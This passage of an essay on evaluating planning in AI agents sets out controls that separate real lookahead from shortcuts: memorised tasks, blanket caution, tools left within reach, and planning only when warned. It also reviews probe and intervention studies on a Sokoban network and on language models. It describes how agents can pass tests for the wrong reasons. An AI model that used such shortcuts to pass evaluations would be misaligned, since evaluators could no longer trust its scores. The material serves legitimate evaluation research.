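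Repeating a task can make an agent's foresight look deeper than it is. In a doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead*, Chambers (2006) studied people solving the 8-puzzle, in which eight tiles slide around a three-by-three grid. Participants earned points for entering more moves in advance. They came to enter about 11 moves at a time when every trial began from the same arrangement, but only about four when the arrangement was new each time. The longer sequences probably came largely from memory, so an evaluator who wants to measure foresight should use each puzzle only once.

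### Avoiding everything that looks risky

An agent that refuses every suspicious option will avoid most traps, even if it doesn't plan ahead. The bicycle shop's rule on personal details guards against one form of this. A more general control is to add harmless options that look like traps. In some buildings, for example, the correct route passes through a door marked "no return", and the unmarked door leads to a dead end.

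The evaluator then compares how often the agent avoids real traps with how often it avoids the look-alikes:

$$D = P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{trap}) - P(\text{avoid} \mid \text{look-alike}).$$

A cautious agent that avoids 95% of the traps and 90% of the look-alikes has a $D$ of only 0.05, despite its high score on traps alone. A planner that avoids the same share of traps but only 10% of the look-alikes has a $D$ of 0.85. The two kinds of door need similar wording, or the agent may learn to tell them apart by their signs.

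### Agents that build their own simulator

An agent can recreate feedback that the test withholds. Suppose the agent in the locked building can run Python. It could enter the map, write a program that simulates moving from room to room, try every route in the simulation, and then walk the one that reached the exit. It would have found that route by trial and error before any real door locked behind it.

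Searching for a plan with a simulator program is internal planning as defined earlier, even if the search is crude, but the source of the simulator matters more. If the agent wrote it from the stated rules, the predictions are its own, and any rule it got wrong will hurt its performance. If the evaluator left a working copy of the building within reach, the agent is getting feedback from the copy instead of predicting the results itself. A coding agent that rehearses a migration on a copy of the database falls between these cases. It foresaw that the migration might go wrong, which takes some planning, but it relied on the copy to find out how.

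A pass of this kind also reflects the combined ability of the agent and its tools. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a system that uses GPT-5.4 to turn each task into a formal PDDL description solved every task in three of the four PlanBench sets, while GPT-5.4 on its own did much worse. The higher score is reliable for deciding whether to deploy the whole system, but it would mislead anyone asking what the model can foresee unaided. Evaluators can run the test with and without code execution, and should keep a record of every program the agent runs.

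### When a planner fails

An agent that plans ahead will still choose badly by day if it believes the doors lock only at night, and it can't discover the mistake without feedback. A quiz on the rules can detect such a misunderstanding. Each question covers a single action: "You are in room 4 and go through the east door. Which doors can you open now?" Answering doesn't require planning ahead, so a wrong answer suggests that the agent misunderstood a rule.

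The quiz also shows how much of a low score the misunderstanding could explain. If an agent predicts the result of one step correctly 90% of the time, and success depends on five such predictions, even perfect planning would give a score of only $0.9^5$, or 59%. The evaluator should quiz a separate copy of the agent, because the questions may alert it to a rule it would otherwise overlook.

A more direct check is to ask the agent to write down all the rules as it understands them, then run its plan under those rules. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) includes prompts that ask a model to describe a task in PDDL and extend the description as it observes more. If the plan reaches the exit under the agent's rules but fails in the real building, the agent planned competently but misunderstood the rules.

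Other planners know the rules but lose track of where they are. The evaluator can detect this by showing them the state after each action. In the building, such a report would give the agent's position, the doors it can open and the objects it is carrying, but not the distance to the exit. Even a bare report may help an agent that only reacts, because it can recognize a room with no open doors as a failure. To check for this, the evaluator can run the scripted greedy agent with and without the reports. If its score is higher with them, the reports reveal too much.

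To test for slips in execution, the evaluator does the opposite and supplies a correct plan, so the agent only has to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task worked this way. *LEAD* (2026) does the same for long puzzles by including the solution strategy in the prompt, and attributes the remaining failures to small errors that build up over many steps.

Ideally, the evaluator also has a script carry out the agent's own plans. Let $E$ be the agent's success rate with a supplied plan, and $Q$ the share of its own plans that work when a script executes them. If errors in planning and execution are independent, the agent's ordinary score should be about $Q \times E$. Suppose an agent reaches the exit in 30% of ordinary runs and 38% of runs with a supplied route, while a script following the agent's own routes reaches it 80% of the time. The product is about 0.30, which matches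 the ordinary score, and most of the failures come from execution. Judging the agent by the 30% alone would badly underrate its foresight.

Such differences can be large. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares agents that write a plan and then act step by step with agents that write a plan and have it executed by a program suited to that type of plan. The programs raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, the household game, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. One of the four types of plan is a search, so some of the gain may come from extra planning rather than more faithful execution.

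### When the test produces the planning

The controls so far assume that an agent plans equally hard in every version of a task, but experiments suggest that people plan more when each move takes more work. In a 1998 paper, the psychologists Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne had people solve the 8-puzzle either by pressing a single key for each move or by typing a command. *Planning with Information Access Costs in Mind* (Waldron, Patrick and colleagues, 2006) reports that the people who typed paused longer between moves and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Payne's student Chambers adds that they also made more statements about planning when they thought aloud, and that they kept their advantage after switching to the easier controls. People also solved a five-disc Tower of Hanoi in fewer moves when each move took more work.

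O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, followed this with three experiments:

- In a slide-jump puzzle, only undoing a move became more costly.
- In the 8-puzzle, the computer locked people out for a short time after every move.
- In an office administration task, people faced the same kind of lockout.

In the two puzzles, the extra burden led people to plan more and find shorter solutions, and the office task showed the same effects. The slide-jump experiment comes closest to comparing reversible twins, because people could make ordinary moves as easily as before. Increasing the penalty for errors was enough to change how they solved the problem.

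O'Hara and Payne had predicted this from the idea that people weigh the effort of thinking against the effort of acting. When a move takes almost no effort, trying it may be quicker than thinking it through, so a person who doesn't plan in that situation may still be able to plan.

Waldron and colleagues found a similar effect with 72 students, who rearranged coloured blocks on a grid to match a target pattern. Typing a command took about 2.5 seconds longer than pressing an arrow key. The students who typed averaged 35.8 moves, compared with 44.6 for those who used arrow keys, and they made fewer errors.

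The same experiment shows that making information harder to get can worsen planning. When the students had to uncover the target pattern and wait 2.5 seconds to see it, they looked at it far less often, and their average rose from 38.0 moves to 42.4. An evaluator who penalizes an agent for inspecting the map may therefore make it plan worse and mistake the result for a lack of foresight, so the test should increase the penalty only for errors.

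Programmers showed a comparable pattern when computers were shared. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971) gave 20 people a planning problem and locked some of them out of the computer after each set of results. Those who waited five minutes did better work in less time than those with free access, but an eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users.

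These experiments show less clearly how far ahead people looked. Chambers notes that costly moves may only make people consider the next move more carefully. When he forced people to enter at least three moves of the 8-puzzle at a time, their performance did not improve and may have worsened. Rewarding people for looking ahead worked better than forcing them to.

Language models may not respond to an action's drawbacks for the same reasons people do. For example, typing a longer command doesn't tire them. But Zhao and colleagues found that agents acted more readily when a tool's description included a promise that the action was reversible, so a statement about permanence can change what an agent does.

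### Whether the agent can plan, and whether it usually does

A pass on an irreversible task shows that an agent can plan when it knows that errors are final, but not that it plans when errors can be undone. A high score on the reversible version of the task doesn't show this either, because the agent could have reached it by retrying. This matters in practice because an agent that plans only when warned may be careless with a tool whose documentation doesn't mention that deletion is permanent.

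To test whether an agent chooses the right door simply because it routinely traces its route, an evaluator can use the same buildings in two groups of runs. In one group, the instructions state that every door locks behind the agent, and the doors do lock. In the other, the instructions do not mention locks, and the doors stay open. The map shows the dead-end corridors in both groups, so an agent that routinely traces its route will choose the right door whether or not it expects a lock.

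Only the choice at the first junction should count, because the agent makes it before any door can reveal the difference. Suppose an agent chooses correctly in 95% of 200 buildings when warned and in 60% of another 200 when not warned. That difference of 35 percentage points, give or take about 7, would be strong evidence that the agent can look ahead but often doesn't unless warned. If it scored 95% in both groups, it would seem to look ahead without needing a warning, at least in buildings like these.

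The warning might work only by prompting the agent to think for longer. Chambers describes an experiment by Delaney and colleagues in which people who planned complete solutions to water-jar puzzles before acting needed fewer moves than people told only to use as few moves as possible, so people could plan better than they did by default. To check whether the same is true of the agent, a third group of runs could include an instruction to plan the whole route first, with no mention of locks. If this group does as well as the warned group, the agent needed a reminder to think rather than the information about the locks.

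Each group should start with no memory of the others. People in the 1998 experiment kept their more careful approach when they moved to the easier controls, and an agent that keeps notes between runs could do the same.

### Controls for each explanation

The table lists explanations of a false pass first, then explanations of a false fail. The last row covers planning that is real but may depend on the warning. The greedy agent, replanner and full solver are the scripts already used to filter tasks.

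| Possible explanation | Control | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The task needs no lookahead | Run a scripted greedy agent | The greedy agent also passes |
| The task needs no planning for failure | Run several replanners and a full solver | A replanner does as well as the solver |
| Cached policy | Change a rule or the goal, and tell the agent | The score falls, although the agent answers questions about the new rules correctly |
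| Memorised task | Rename objects and actions, and write new tasks | The score falls on renamed or new tasks of equal difficulty |
| Blanket caution | Add harmless look-alikes | The agent avoids them almost as often as real traps |
| The agent's tools do the lookahead | Record its programs, and repeat the test without code execution | The agent fails without code execution |
| The task is unfair or impossible | Give a full solver only the information the agent has | The solver fails too |
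| Wrong model of the rules | Quiz a separate copy, and run the plan under the agent's own rules | The agent answers wrongly, or its plan works only under its own rules |
| Losing track of the state | Add state reports that reveal nothing about success | The agent's score rises, but the scripted greedy agent's does not |
| Slips in execution | Supply a correct plan | The agent still fails |
| Planning only when warned | Compare first choices with and without the warning that actions are final | The first choice is clearly worse without the warning |

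The evaluator should run the scripted agents first, because they are cheap and can show that a task is useless before the evaluator pays for any model runs. The evaluator should also give the quiz whenever the rules or names change. An agent that has misunderstood the new rules will do worse on the changed version even if it plans well, and without the quiz the evaluator would probably attribute the lower score to habit.

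## Checking the verdict against the agent's internals

Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that followed a fixed rule but made nearly the same choices as a planner. An agent may pass a test by using a habit that nobody has thought of, even after the evaluator has ruled out all the known ones. Looking inside the agent gives a different kind of evidence. If an agent plans in its activations, they should represent its future actions before it takes them, and altering that representation should alter the actions.

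Both parts are necessary. Suppose an agent is walking down a corridor that bends left, and we can tell from its activations that it will turn left in five steps. The activations may only encode the shape of the corridor.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. They run the network many times, save its activations and note what the agent did later. For each possible answer $k$, a linear probe learns a list of weights $w_k$ and computes a score from the activations $g$:

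$$l_k = w_k \cdot g.$$

The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it cannot compute the answer itself. They may also train a second probe on what the agent sees, such as the game board. If the second probe predicts just as well, the activations add nothing beyond what the agent sees.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Researchers test this with an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations while the network runs and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. They can add $w_k$ to the activations to push the network towards answer $k$, or copy in activations from a different run (*activation patching*).

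### A Sokoban network that behaves like a planner

The most thorough work of this kind is on a small network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle with permanent dead ends. Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) using model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play without providing a model of the game or a search program. The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Most later work examines a version that updates this memory three times before each move.

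The DRC solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. That score alone is weak evidence of planning, since an ordinary convolutional network solved 92%. Guez and colleagues relied instead on how the DRC performed on unfamiliar levels and with extra time. After training on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version. The DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

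To test the effect of thinking time, the researchers forced the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, but the network could keep updating its memory. With this delay, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network did not improve. A network that only mapped each board directly to a move would not benefit from the delay. An evaluator can run a similar test on a language model by varying how much it may write before its first irreversible action.

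Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, and asked whether a network that perfectly imitated a planner should count as one. Their evidence doesn't rule out that the extra steps only help the network finish processing the board.

### Finding the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and probed it for two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe had 160 weights and read only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network stored for that square.

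These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The predictions became steadily more accurate during five forced thinking steps, so the extra time was improving the plan. That is hard to explain if the network was only reading the board.

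Bush and colleagues then tried to make the network follow a worse plan. They designed 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 25 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The network normally took the short route. They edited its memory to mark the short route as unused and to point the first move along the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using randomly generated probes.

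| Layer edited | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits diverted the player about 30% of the time, so a modest success rate for the trained probes would have been weak evidence. The trained probes did much better than the random edits in every layer.

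Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a network of the same design on standard hard levels, which a greedy player cannot solve. Their box probe predicted pushes 50 steps in advance with at least 90% accuracy, once they excluded the first five steps of each level, when the plan was still forming. They also made the smallest edit that would raise a probe's score to a chosen value $\alpha$:

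$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p),$$

where $h$ is the original activations and $p$ is the probe's weights for the desired direction. If the score is already high enough, the edit changes nothing.

Editing a box's direction changed the push as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have sent a box straight into a dead end. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Editing the player's direction worked only 7.1% of the time, although this kind of edit had worked more often than box edits in Bush and colleagues' levels.

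The difference probably comes from how the two groups intervened. Bush and colleagues blocked the whole short path, on levels where a second path was available. Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square and left the rest of the plan in place, so the network's memory became inconsistent. When they stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### Pacing before a permanent move

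The network sometimes walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, before the network had made many permanent moves. They measured the plan's quality by how well the probe's predictions matched what the network later did. The score was 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere, and it rose about 60% faster per step during circles.

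Forcing the network to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of the circles it walked early in a level. Replacing individual circles with the same number of steps standing still left its later moves unchanged for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The network had apparently learned to delay irreversible moves until its plan was ready.

Extra thinking also kept the network from pushing boxes greedily. The network solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned an immediate reward but could block the remaining boxes.

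### How far the internals confirmed the verdict

The internal evidence supports the main claim Guez and colleagues made from behaviour. The network holds a plan many steps long, improves it with time and uses it to choose moves. Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the network saved during its first 50 million training steps. Versions with more accurate plans tended to gain more from thinking time, which links the internal evidence to the behavioural test.

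How the network arrives at the plan is less clear. Bush and colleagues think it searches forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigns values to competing plans and picks the best, though they have low confidence in this negative result. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later explained part of the mechanism. They found connections in the network that encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. These connections extend routes from boxes and targets. When a route meets an obstacle, they erase its last few steps so that another route can develop.

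This fits the definition of internal planning used here, because the predicted effects of moves shape the plan before the network acts. The definition does not require the network to compare complete plans.

### Calibrating a test on a network known to plan

An evaluator can check a behavioural test by running it on this network, which plans, and on scripted greedy agents, which don't. If the test classes the network as reactive or the greedy agents as planners, it is probably faulty.

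The matched tasks described earlier would suit it well. The main experiments of Guez, Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues used Sokoban with permanent moves and did not compare it with a reversible version. As far as those studies go, this calibration remains to be done. It could run as follows:

1. Use a Sokoban solver to sort levels by how far ahead a player must look to see that a tempting push is fatal.
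2. Run the network and a greedy script on shallow and deep levels under the ordinary rules.
3. Run both again with a referee that puts the board back whenever a push makes the level unsolvable, up to three times per level. Leave the network's memory untouched.
4. Repeat all the runs with six forced thinking steps at the start.

If the test works, making pushes permanent should lower the script's score much more than the network's on deep levels. Thinking steps should reduce the network's losses and leave the script's unchanged. If both scores fall equally, the evaluator should first check that the deep levels are within the network's range, and then look for faults in the traps or the referee.

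The referee is necessary because the network has no undo action. The evaluator could train a new copy that has one, but a network that can undo its mistakes during training may never learn to plan.

The runs need many levels because the effect of thinking time is small. If the levels are not paired, an evaluator needs roughly 1,250 per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change from a success rate of about 70%. Detecting a five-point difference between two such changes takes about twice as many levels per condition. This is feasible because the network has only 1.29 million parameters and Taufeeque and colleagues used a public set of 50,000 medium levels.

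Calibration could also reveal problems with controls that seem sensible. Changing the rules can expose a cached policy in a language model, but the Sokoban network cannot take new rules as input, and its knowledge of how boxes move is fixed in its weights. It would probably fail after a rule change, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it follows a cached policy. Moving the targets or walls is a fairer control because they appear in the network's input. A score that penalises wasted steps would also count pacing against the network, although pacing is part of how it plans.

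A test that passes this calibration may still fail on language models because, unlike the Sokoban network, they can misread instructions, write notes and refuse to act.

### Language models planning a few words ahead

Researchers have found planning in the activations of language models too, but over much shorter distances. Many of them study rhyming couplets, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word the model has already read. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, about eight tokens before the word appeared (a token is a word or part of one).

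In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at later positions in the line. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words. The models therefore seemed to prepare the rhyme in advance.

Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with another rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of its attempts (95% interval 48% to 78%), while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. Those two did switch when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the last word of the first line, so they apparently use that word directly when producing the rhyme. In both models, the information at the line break was readable but had almost no effect. An evaluator relying on probes alone would have credited all three models with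 a plan there.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also requires a causal effect on the future word and expects the words in between to change.

In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it needs to already represent "accountant" internally. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest was consistently good at this. The researchers found internal features that represent the upcoming word. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made "an" more likely in cases the model had got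 wrong. This meets their standard for planning, though the model is planning only one word ahead.

The same models did less well on couplets. When the researchers suppressed one rhyme and amplified another, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%. However, the words it wrote before the rhyme suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the model had planned the rhyme but had not planned the rest of the line to fit it.

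Hanna and Ameisen cite stronger evidence from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues. Given a line about someone grabbing a carrot, the model activated a representation of "rabbit" and wrote a line that led up to that word. Editing the representation changed both the final word and the words before it. Of these results, this one shows the strict kind of planning over the longest span, which is one line of verse.

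### How many steps a model can plan without writing

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many dependent steps a model can work through, which couplets do not show. They used a graph in which several branches of equal length run outwards from a centre. The model is given the connections in jumbled order and the name of the last point on one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch, without writing any reasoning. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the branches, so the model has to trace the whole branch.

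A small network trained from scratch did detectably better than chance on problems of up to three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did so on up to five steps after training on the task, and GPT-5.4 on up to seven with its reasoning turned off and only a few examples to learn from. The range over which each model is reliable may be shorter. Models trained to trace the branch in writing solved graphs that required 20 steps, the most anyone tried, after only 20 training updates.

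This test is behavioural, but it helps in interpreting other behavioural tests. If a model avoids traps 20 steps deep without writing anything first, that is well beyond the range found here, so the evaluator should check for a shortcut. The same result is unremarkable if the model writes first.

Other work confirms that much of the planning happens in the text. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models that were reasoning in writing about 12 kinds of task. In one, a model had to determine whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times. The accuracy of probes for the final answer stayed near chance while the model counted and exceeded 90% only at the last digit. On easier questions, the early activations gave a rough indication of the answer.

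Written reasoning can also make an agent's next action easier to read from its activations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent running GPT-OSS-20B. A random guess would predict the agent's next action 25% of the time. The simplest probe predicted it 45.5% of the time before the agent reasoned and 50.6% afterwards. A slightly larger probe reached 66.5% after reasoning. Accuracy fell for longer sequences of actions.

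### From a line of verse to a software task

A coding agent has to plan much further ahead. For *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) collected 22,714 attempts at SWE-bench tasks by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The median attempt took 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens, several thousand times the distance from a line break to the rhyme at the end of the next line.

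Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an agent's program would pass its tests some number of steps later. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random success higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. For Laguna-XS.2, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later on SWE-bench Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. At 50 steps ahead, it was still about 0.52 and 0.60. They conclude that agents anticipate programs they have not yet written, up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

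I think this conclusion goes too far. The probes predict whether the work will succeed, not what the agent will do. If the activations reflect how hard a task is, a probe can predict later success even when the agent has no plan. That would explain why the accuracy levels off above chance. Silva and colleagues trained and tested the probes on different tasks, which stops the probes from relying on memorised tasks, but they could still recognise difficult ones. Also, the median attempt included only two edits, so the program often hadn't changed 25 steps later.

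Silva and colleagues made up to ten attempts at each task, so their data could support a better test. They could check whether a probe separates successes from failures on the same task, counting only cases where the agent changes the program in between. They could also train a classifier on the agent's transcript. If it predicts success as well as the probe does, the probe may be reading a plan the agent has already written down. They did not edit the activations, and they acknowledge that the agents may not use the information.

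The 50-step result in Sokoban is much stronger than the 25-step result in coding because the Sokoban probe identified particular pushes, and editing the activations changed those pushes. No comparable experiment in these studies shows a language model holding a plan for a long software task in its activations.

### When the plan is in the agent's notes

The plan for a long task may not be in the activations. In SMB Bench, for example, the agent has to keep its plan in its notebook or work it out again each morning. A pass on the behavioural test therefore still stands if a probe finds no trace of next week's orders, because the agent may write its plan one step at a time and read it back when needed.

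Evaluators can intervene on notes much as researchers intervene on activations. Suppose a building has two equally good routes to the exit, and the agent has written down the eastern one. The evaluator changes the note to the western route before the agent's next turn. If the agent goes west, the note controls its actions. If it still goes east, it is either ignoring its notes or working out the route again from the map. Deleting the note in another copy of the run shows whether the agent can reconstruct a plan without it.

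The evaluator can also replace the route in the agent's note with one that ends behind a locked door. An agent that checks the route against the map will reject it. If the agent follows the route instead, it is no longer checking where its actions lead, though it may have planned well when it wrote the original note.
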